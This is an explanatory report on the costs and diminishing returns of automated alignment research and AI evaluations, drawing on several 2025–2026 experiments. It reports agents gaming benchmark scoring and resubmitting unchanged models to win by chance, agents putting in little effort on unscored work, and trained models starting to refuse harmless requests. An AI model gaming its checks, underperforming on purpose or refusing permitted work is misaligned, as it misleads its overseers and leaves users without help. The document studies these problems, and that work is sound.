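- Agents can produce far more research, which gives reviewers less time for each result and hides more connections between results.
- Solutions for systems much more capable than people may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

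The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues support the point about volume putting pressure on reviewers with a 2012 review of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. The point about training is plausible given how companies train models, but they report no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI research. The last reason concerns systems that don't yet exist. Bowkis and colleagues propose a study that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses agents to try to find them.

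Reviewers in other sciences also miss errors, and later work often corrects them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, correction could come too late, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

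So far, correction has worked reasonably well on deployed models. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's models became much better behaved over six months in 2025. After the company added training data targeting one kind of harmful agent behaviour, the rate of that behaviour fell to essentially zero. Leike expects the move to automated alignment researchers to be gradual, so that safeguards can improve along with the models.

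Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on models weaker than people, but doubt that the results will carry over to stronger models. If each generation of models differs only slightly from the last, most errors should appear while they are still easy to fix. A sudden jump in ability would remove that protection, and researchers can't safely run the experiment that would show whether the results carry over.

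### The cost of checking

Suppose a safety programme spends $7 million a year on well-specified work, such as writing code and running experiments, and $3 million on choosing what to study, checking the results and deciding what they mean. If AI agents make the well-specified work 20 times cheaper, it costs $350,000, and the same research costs $3.35 million in total instead of $10 million. The other work then makes up about 90% of the total. Even if the agents were free, the programme would still cost $3 million, so automating the well-specified work can't cut its costs by more than a factor of about 3.3.

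If a share p of the cost falls by a factor of s, the new total cost is (1 − p) + p/s times the old one. However large s becomes, the total cost cannot fall by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p).

| Share of cost that becomes 20 times cheaper | New total cost | Overall saving | Limit if that share became free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.9-fold | 2-fold |
| 70% | 33.5% | 3.0-fold | 3.3-fold |
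| 90% | 14.5% | 6.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 5.95% | 17-fold | 100-fold |

Leike, then at OpenAI, used the same reasoning in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said AI would have to do something like 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to multiply research output by 100 or 1,000.

The size of the remaining share in practice is uncertain. Leike now estimates that his team spends only a very small fraction of its alignment research time on decisions that depend on research taste (a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing). If those decisions took 2% of the time, the saving would be at most 50-fold. But a commenter on his post objected that the whole process requires judgement, including how an agent structures its code, what it plots and which patterns it reports. There are too many of these choices to check them all. Many probably don't affect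 the conclusion, but a reviewer can't always tell in advance which ones do.

A small piece of evidence from Anthropic suggests that the remainder was large in late 2025. According to Leike, Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code by the end of that year. Yet in an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November, alignment managers were willing to give up only 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to staff, their answers would imply that the tools raised output by about 11–33%. More capable models have come out since, and the managers' answers are a weak measure of output.

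The calculation for the $10 million programme also assumes that AI-made results are as likely to be right as the old ones. Suppose a team spends $70,000 producing each candidate result and $30,000 checking it, and half of its results hold up. Each sound finding then costs $200,000. With agents, producing a candidate costs $3,500 and checking it still costs $30,000, so a sound finding costs $67,000 if half the candidates still hold up. If only one in six holds up, a sound finding costs $201,000, slightly more than it did without agents.

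Imperfect checking makes this worse. Suppose the team checks 60 candidates, and its reviewers accept every sound one and one in ten flawed ones. If half the candidates are sound, the team accepts 30 sound findings and 3 false ones, so 9% of what it accepts is wrong. If only ten are sound, it accepts 10 sound findings and 5 false ones, so a third is wrong. If agents' errors are also harder to spot, and reviewers accept one in five flawed candidates, half is wrong. The team would see only that it had accepted 20 findings at a modest cost each.

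This doesn't prove that marginal cost rises with the budget. The cost of the next sound finding could stay at its new, lower level if teams could buy more checking at the same price. It will rise if good reviewers are scarce or if new results overlap with existing evidence, as when a paper depends on the same theory as the previous ten.

### Whether checking can also become cheaper

One way to lower the cost of checking is to break a hard task into parts that people can judge more easily. Several methods for supervising capable AI systems, often called scalable oversight, use this idea. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single point, and a person judges only that point.

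Some of the parts will still require judgement. A person assessing a new agent's safety might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to it, and experts could disagree. Decomposition helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far this is true of alignment research. Their second objection is that existing methods don't properly combine parts whose errors are correlated, so a reviewer could judge each of ten papers correctly and still not know how likely the papers were to fail together.

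Research benchmarks already use a simple form of decomposition. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes research tasks that come with a list of yes-or-no questions about the agent's work. The questions cover, for instance, whether the agent built the proposed method, prepared the right data, ran independent repetitions and tested for statistical significance. People checked and revised every question to make sure it was necessary, clear and distinct from the others. This work is mostly done once, because the same list can be used for every later attempt at the task. But an agent could meet all of these points and still draw the wrong conclusion from its results.

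Another approach is to have people grade an AI agent on a task they have just done themselves. In *Benchmarking real work*, rohuang suggests that engineers record the state of a project before they start a task, complete it, and then compare an agent's attempt with their own. The target is for each grading to take no more than about 5% of the time a skilled person needs for the task. For a 40-hour task that is two hours, so 20 gradings would take as long as doing the task once. Grading each extra attempt would still take two hours of a skilled person's time unless an AI judge could take over, and rohuang expects some exploratory research and strategy writing to remain out of reach.

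Bowkis and colleagues also suggest reducing the amount that people have to read. One agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The new studies would be scored by how well it succeeded. This could save reviewers a lot of time, but studies that faithfully reproduced the original conclusions would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

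Another hope is that skills learned on easily checked tasks will carry over to tasks that are hard to check. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it also learns to design a better test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such training can be no better than the tests themselves. To find out whether the skill had carried over, someone would have to judge the new test, which was already the hard task.

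The newest evidence comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), published in October. *TasteVal* measures one part of research taste, which is how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports back. On each of eight tasks, models and human experts could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

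Claude Opus 5.5 did best. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, it used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore come more from reaching a given result sooner than from reaching better results.

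This is evidence against the view that AI systems are incapable of research judgement, but much weaker evidence that the skill extends to tasks that are hard to supervise. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. They gave the models a fixed problem and a score after each submission, so no model had to decide what was worth studying or whether the score measured the right thing.

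Greenblatt at Redwood Research found in April that AI systems seemed to barely try on work without such scores, especially conceptual writing. He attributes much of the wider problem to how companies grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Leike reported little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks, although his team had focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. Both accounts predate Opus 5.5, and Greenblatt's is based on personal experience.

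A fairer test would use research questions with known answers that the agent has never seen. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) comes close. It turns published papers into 100 tasks that describe what earlier work left unresolved, without giving a method or the paper's conclusions, which serve as the answer key. But the papers date from 2024 onward, so a model trained on more recent text may have read some of the answers. The published conclusions can also be wrong.

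Researchers can also turn fuzzy tasks into well-specified ones by inventing better measures. TasteVal does this for experimental judgement, though each task takes about 30 hours to design and the experts add a further cost. Leike argues that alignment researchers have already done it in several areas. Anthropic measures its models' behaviour by having one AI system place them in tempting situations and another judge what they do. It has also had agents try to improve a score for how well a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger model. Where no such score exists, Leike suggests writing a list of criteria, letting agents optimise against it and revising it whenever they find a way to cheat.

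Someone still has to decide whether the score tracks what matters, so some of the difficulty moves to choosing the measure. This can still save work, because a team chooses a measure once and may use it thousands of times. But a mistake in the measure affects every study that relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this danger to grow once agents start to invent their own measures. Leike also concedes that the automated audits are very imperfect, though he calls them the best measure available. He expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once people no longer understand what models are doing.

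Leike also suggests letting agents with poor judgement try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and replicate those many times. Replication would catch results that were due to chance, but not mistakes that every copy of the agent makes. Trying many ideas also brings back the rising cost of blind search.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes a broader case for optimism. Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is especially hard to evaluate, because people have little to rely on except their own thinking. But he expects automated empirical research to help a great deal with the rest, since agents could run many experiments on oversight methods and ways to detect scheming. Some of the money saved on well-specified work would then go towards making checking cheaper.

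The potential gain is large. Once agents have cut the total cost of the $10 million programme to $3.35 million, making their work free would save only another $350,000, while cutting the cost of the remaining $3 million of work by two-thirds would save $2 million.

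## What extra hours of automated alignment research bought

Two experiments at Anthropic tested automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves) on well-specified problems. The agents tried to raise a score that people had chosen in advance. Every attempt was scored, so the records show roughly how much each further hour of work added. The gains are measured in benchmark points, which may or may not correspond to less risk.

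### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues study a small version of that problem. A weak language model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the strong model to do almost as well as it would have with correct labels.

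The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher has 60% accuracy, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

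The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, starting from the researchers' code and sharing their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 agent hours, their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent hour.

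If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid people in its second experiment, their seven days of work cost $16,800. On that guess, the agents cost about as much as the researchers and recovered four times as much of the gap.

The 0.97 somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on that test. They also found several ways to game the scoring that the researchers had not predicted. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method found this way on data the agents have never worked with.

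Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports how two of the methods scored on new tasks, with the settings adjusted for each task but the methods unchanged. The best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made matters worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

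The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it had scored only 0.78 on the original task. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too simple, and a single trial can't settle the matter. Still, the first $18,000 had not yet bought a method shown to improve a production model.

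### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment covered ten problems instead of one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small open models to stop misbehaving in specific ways. The models had two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five more agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and waited for a monitoring model to approve the code. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one high-end chip. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the result with all five agents. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected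 any method that clearly damaged the target's general abilities.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. It is the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so it favors methods that help on all of them. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, and one that closes 80%, 80% and 0% scores zero.

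| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answers | 60% |
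| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues tested further still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also made the models behave better in almost all of the automated audits, which used an open-source tool called Petri.

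This success depended on having several benchmarks for each failure. When one team of agents could see only a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% on a second, and did worse than the untrained model on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but on average almost none of the improvement carried over to the others. Agent hours were cheap, but the quality of the results was limited by the tests people had assembled and checked by hand.

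The methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions. Scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the automatic check because it tested too few examples to tell a drop of that size from chance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of the paper, therefore claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

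A monitor detected cheating by the agents in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some initial alignment training but little of what Anthropic normally does before release. Sonnet tried to fix all ten failures together. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

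Anthropic describes the winning solution, which used roughly 2,400 training examples, as about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 worked directly on the audit that produced the score, while Anthropic's full training has to cover many behaviours that the audit leaves out. The comparison also seems to count training examples, which are a poor measure of what either procedure cost. It therefore doesn't show that the last seven points cost 15,000 times as much as the first 65.

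### Why $22, $4 and $150 an hour don't compare

Chen and colleagues report that an agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. The agent rate in the first experiment was $22. Each of these rates covers different things, so they don't show that agents became five times cheaper in four months or that an agent now costs less than 3% of what a person does.

| Hourly rate | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
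|---|---|---|
| $22 | One agent in the first experiment, with model use and computing | People's time for building the tests and checking results |
| $4 | One agent in the second experiment, model use only | Chips for training and scoring, people's time |
| $150 | One person's time | Chips, and the work of turning the idea into code |

In the second experiment, five agents working for 48 hours would use at most $960 worth of model time per failure, at $4 per agent hour. They tried about 160 methods in a typical run. Training each for half an hour takes 80 chip hours, which adds $320 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip hour. The total is roughly $1,280, or about $8 per method, before the cost of scoring.

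The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, which comes to about $130 of model use for five agents. A human idea cost up to $1,200, since people had up to eight hours for each one at $150 an hour. The 28 people in the comparison submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They all had at least one year of experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures.

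But the people never saw a result. They wrote down a method, and Chen and colleagues ran it as described, with no chance for revision. The agents could try something, see which benchmark it had failed on, and try again about 150 times. This was a large advantage because a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. One round of feedback might have raised some of those scores.

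On deception, the failure with the most detailed figures, six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, and the agents' best method closed 82%. Anthropic reports that this method did 20% better than the best human idea, which puts that idea at about 68%. That is fairly close, given that the person who proposed it couldn't test it. Both the idea and the method relied on training the model to give the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it. Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

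### Where the gains came

Across the ten runs, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run and gained the remaining 20% over the other three-quarters. On average, a point gained after the first quarter therefore took about 12 times as many attempts as a point gained during it.

The average final score was 59%. Based on the rough total of $1,280, the first 47 points cost about $7 each and the last 12 about $80 each. The first quarter of the spending therefore yielded about 80% of the final score. On the square-root curve from the start of this report, it would have yielded half, so these runs flattened faster and came closer to the logarithmic curve.

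Part of this flattening follows from the scale. No method can close more than 100% of a gap, so a run that has reached 96%, as on reward hacking, has almost nothing left to gain. The same limit applies to the first experiment, where going from a PGR of 0.93 to 0.97 cuts the remaining gap from 0.07 to 0.03. That is a reduction of about 57%, the same as going from 0.23 to 0.67. Returns diminish sharply between those two steps when measured in points, but not when measured as proportional reductions in the remaining gap.

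Some runs stalled far below the cap, so it doesn't explain why they slowed down. On sycophancy, the agents had closed 23.3% of the gap after 150 methods and 26.4% after about 220. Each percentage point took an average of six or seven methods in the first stretch and more than 20 in the second.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in two longer runs, in which 12 agents worked for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They combined ten kinds of harmful behaviour into one score, where 100 would mean perfect behaviour on all ten. The best scores for the 32-billion-parameter model rose as follows.

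| Period | Best score at the end | Points gained | Agent hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 11.2 | 11.2 | 2 |
| Rest of the first day | 17.1 | 5.9 | 44 |
| Days 2 and 3 | 18.3 | 1.1 | about 510 |
| Days 4 to 7 | 21.6 | 3.4 | about 340 |

The cost per point rose more than 150-fold, but not steadily, because a late discovery made the last four days more productive than the two before. The larger model gained four points in the first two hours and reached 20 by the end of the first day and 39 around the third. The agents then made 112 more submissions over the last 80 hours without improving on that.

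In these two runs, much of the flattening came from a rule against making models less helpful. The highest-scoring submission for the 32-billion-parameter model reached 48, more than twice the winning score, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. Every submission that scored between 21.6 and 48 failed the same check. These submissions made the model safer but less helpful, and a count of agent hours doesn't include that loss.

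Selection inflates the curves, because each one tracks the best result so far and every score contains some luck. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50% of the gap, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about five points. The best measured score would then be about 63% on average, so the curve would climb by about 13 points even though no method was better than any other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and use the unseen benchmarks and the audits to guard against it.

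The shape of the average curve is also close to what blind search would produce. In the best-of-N calculation, the best of 40 random ideas lies about 81% as far above the average as the best of 160. Agents that learned nothing from their results could therefore also have reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. The fast early progress is not evidence that the actual agents learned from their results, though they probably did learn something, since later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones.

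The value of the later gains is even less clear. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking, using Petri's 1-to-10 scale, where lower is safer.

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | At the 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

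A mid-ranked method achieved nearly all of the improvement that the audit could detect. It delivered 6.2 of the 6.6 points on prompt injection, and on deception the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one. If output is measured by audited behaviour, the cost of each further unit rises even faster than the benchmark curve suggests. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods tested on two failures are a small sample. Further gains on the benchmarks may no longer improve audited behaviour, or such small models may already be about as safe as they can get. Returns may also be logarithmic, in which case they would look flat on a linear scale even while they continued.

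Experiments on sycophancy by Chen and colleagues show that the range of permitted methods can matter more than the number of attempts. When agents could use only plain supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers, they closed at most 6% of the gap. One of these restricted teams could create any training data and proposed more methods than any other team, yet it finished last with 4.5%. Allowing one more technique raised the result to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. They also fit the distinction between moving along a cost curve and shifting it, because extra attempts added little compared with a new technique.

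The steep rise within a run may not matter much to a funder, who can spend the money on another failure instead. Each of the ten runs had roughly the same budget, so the cost of treating one more failure was about constant, though the yield ranged from 26% to 96%. That cost should stay about constant as long as there are further failures with good benchmarks. However, Chen and colleagues picked ten failures that researchers had already studied widely, and chose a target model for each with plenty of room to improve, both of which favour cheap gains.

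### Whether human directions help

The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether agents need people to set their research direction. This affects costs because people's attention is expensive and hard to scale up. If every team of agents needs an experienced researcher to direct it, the number of such researchers limits how many teams can run.

Wen and colleagues found that giving agents separate research directions helped a great deal. Each of the nine agents got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the model's internal workings or reweighting the data, and the team ended with a PGR of 0.97. A second team of nine without these directions soon converged on a few similar ideas and ended with a PGR almost three times the human baseline, so below 0.7.

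Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting with a human-written idea. They started 30 runs with one and 30 without, and the two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, they also compared teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each of the five agents had a different one, running each arrangement seven times. The teams with no human idea did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

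They measured the variety of methods with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every recent attempt uses the same kind of method and three bits when attempts are spread evenly over eight kinds. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all the teams were near 0.4 bits, meaning that most of each team's recent attempts used the same kind of method.

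The second result comes from many more runs than the first, for which Wen and colleagues ran only one team in each condition. But the experiments tested different kinds of help. Vague directions leave an agent free to choose its own approach, whereas the human ideas in the second experiment were complete proposals that the agents had to implement faithfully before changing them. During development, Wen and colleagues had also tried giving agents specific ideas written by Claude, and found that they did much worse than with vague directions.

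The unguided agents in the second experiment also had human ideas to draw on, because they began by surveying published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single published technique. Weak-to-strong training has no such dominant technique, so directing agents toward different approaches may have helped more there. The second experiment also used a newer model, which may have needed less guidance.

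Variety may not be valuable in itself. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more widely did not score higher. Chen and colleagues also tried to force novelty by rejecting any proposal that an AI judge found too predictable. On sycophancy, this raised the score from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the audit. On power seeking, the score stayed the same and the audit result improved considerably.

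The cost of human direction differed widely between the two experiments. In the first, a researcher might take an hour to write the nine vague prompts, while the run cost $18,000. In the second, a human idea cost up to $1,200, close to the rough total of $1,280 for a whole run, and brought no measurable gain. People also chose the problem and the measure of success in both cases, and neither experiment tested whether agents could make those choices.

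Longer runs might also have made the results harder to understand, if the agents had kept adding tricks to their methods. In the first experiment, methods became more complex early on and then levelled off while scores kept rising. In the second, complexity rose throughout on every failure. But when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones scored either slightly better or worse. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with such ideas would have. They expect this to change if agents optimise for scores alone.

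### Harder failures and open-ended questions

Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks partly because automated research is more dangerous where people can't reliably judge the result, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. They also warn that progress could slow as the problems get harder. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour on one chip. But more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them.

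Testing a method could cost far more when failures are rare and tasks are long. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task), each lasting two days. It would take about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If each rollout costs $4 an hour in model use, testing a single method costs $576,000, compared with about $8 per method in the ten short runs. The week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model is an early sign of this increase. Each of its 12 agents had eight chips, which comes to about 47 chip hours per scored attempt if all the chips ran throughout.

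Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work, so that agents run only the most promising. They also look for cheap, short tests that predict the results of long ones. They worry that alignment may otherwise improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A separate problem is that agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

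Many research questions have no score either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to chips for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

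The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped these hypotheses too soon, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and settled for weak negative results. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours.

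More money would not obviously have helped, since one agent used just over a third of its model credit and the other used 40%. An extra 24 hours made little difference. The agent on the persona project used part of that time to test a new method, which failed, and recorded another negative result. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same faults. Spending more on each step did help. Earlier trials in which the model did no extended reasoning went so badly that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send the papers out for review.

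The agents did get written feedback from AI reviewers, which read their drafts repeatedly. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never looked for a better approach. In the Anthropic experiments, an agent could see from a low score on one benchmark where its method had failed, and it could test a change within the hour. By contrast, answering a reviewer's complaint that the data were unconvincing required a new study design, which the agents didn't come up with.

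Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded three times in four would still fail on both papers one time in 16. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The logs are more informative than the grades because the same mistakes recurred in every run.

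The experiment does not give a cost for an open-ended finding, because the agents produced only a few minor results that interested the reviewers. One of these, from the persona project, bears on alignment. Training a model on harmful answers in a narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers and with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

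## The cost of running an evaluation

Evaluations of the newest models often run much longer than the half-hour tests in Anthropic's experiments, and running a demanding one once can cost thousands of dollars. The prices here mainly cover model use, computing and automated grading. Writing the tasks and measuring how well people do on them cost extra.

### From question sets to tests that train models

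The simplest evaluations are sets of questions with known answers, but even these are expensive to run in large numbers. HELM, a large collection that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 to run on each model available through a paid service. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates the total for all 30 models at roughly $100,000.

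Agent tests cost more per item because each task requires a whole rollout, which often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

Costs vary widely around that average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that one attempt at a software problem from the same project cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 for one combination of model and scaffold that scored 40%, and $171 for another that scored 42%. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.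 In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for more reasoning left a model's results the same or made them worse.

In the most expensive tests, the agent has to train models itself. *MLE-bench* gives an agent 24 hours on a chip for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, or 1,800 chip hours in total. *PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI, requires an agent to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch.

| Test | What the model or agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
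|---|---|---|
| HELM | Answers questions on many subjects | $85–$10,926 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles requests from airline customers | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and other tools | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

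These figures come from Hugging Face. Most of the tests measure ability, not safety, but a safety test that has an agent do the same kind of work would cost about as much to run.

Most of the PaperBench figure is $400 per paper for running the agent and $66 per paper for grading, or $9,320 for 20 papers. It is based on 2025 prices and o1, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Spending more on grading can quickly bring diminishing returns. Grading a paper took human experts tens of hours, so PaperBench compared several AI judges with human grades, using an accuracy measure on which random guessing scores 0.49.

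| AI judge | Cost per paper | Accuracy (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

Moving from GPT-4o-mini to o3-mini cost about $2.40 for each gain of 0.01. Moving from o3-mini to o1 cost $764 for the last 0.01, and that gain could be due to chance because the comparison included only five graded attempts.

### Why question sets shrink more than agent tests

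Evaluators can often get much the same ranking of models from far fewer questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied the results of 37 models on HELM's main set of about 65,000 questions. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking, and with one question in 400, the models still fell into the same small groups.

Sampling statistics explain most of this. A score's standard error, which measures how far the score is likely to be off by chance, shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points with 65,000 questions and 2 points with 650. Asking a hundredth as many questions therefore makes the error ten times larger, but still small enough to separate models that are ten points apart.

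Models with closer scores took many more questions to separate, so most of the original questions went towards separating models with similar scores. A quarter of the computing was enough to keep the average error rate below 5% for models two places apart in the ranking, and a hundredth was enough for models much further apart. Neighbouring models often swapped places even when Perlitz and colleagues used every question.

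Perlitz and colleagues used this pattern to design a procedure that tests every new model on a few questions and gives the full test only to those likely to rank near the top. This took up to 200 times less computing and changed the ranking only slightly. But they advise against dropping whole subjects to save money, because the choice of subjects affected the ranking much more than the number of questions did.

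Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut. The eight that Ndzomga studied contain between 45 and 307 tasks each, so a hundredfold cut would leave about three tasks in the largest. Ndzomga instead keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that all agents solve, or that none do, can't distinguish one agent from another. A result is most informative about an agent's ability when the agent's probability p of solving the task is 0.5, where p(1 − p) is highest.

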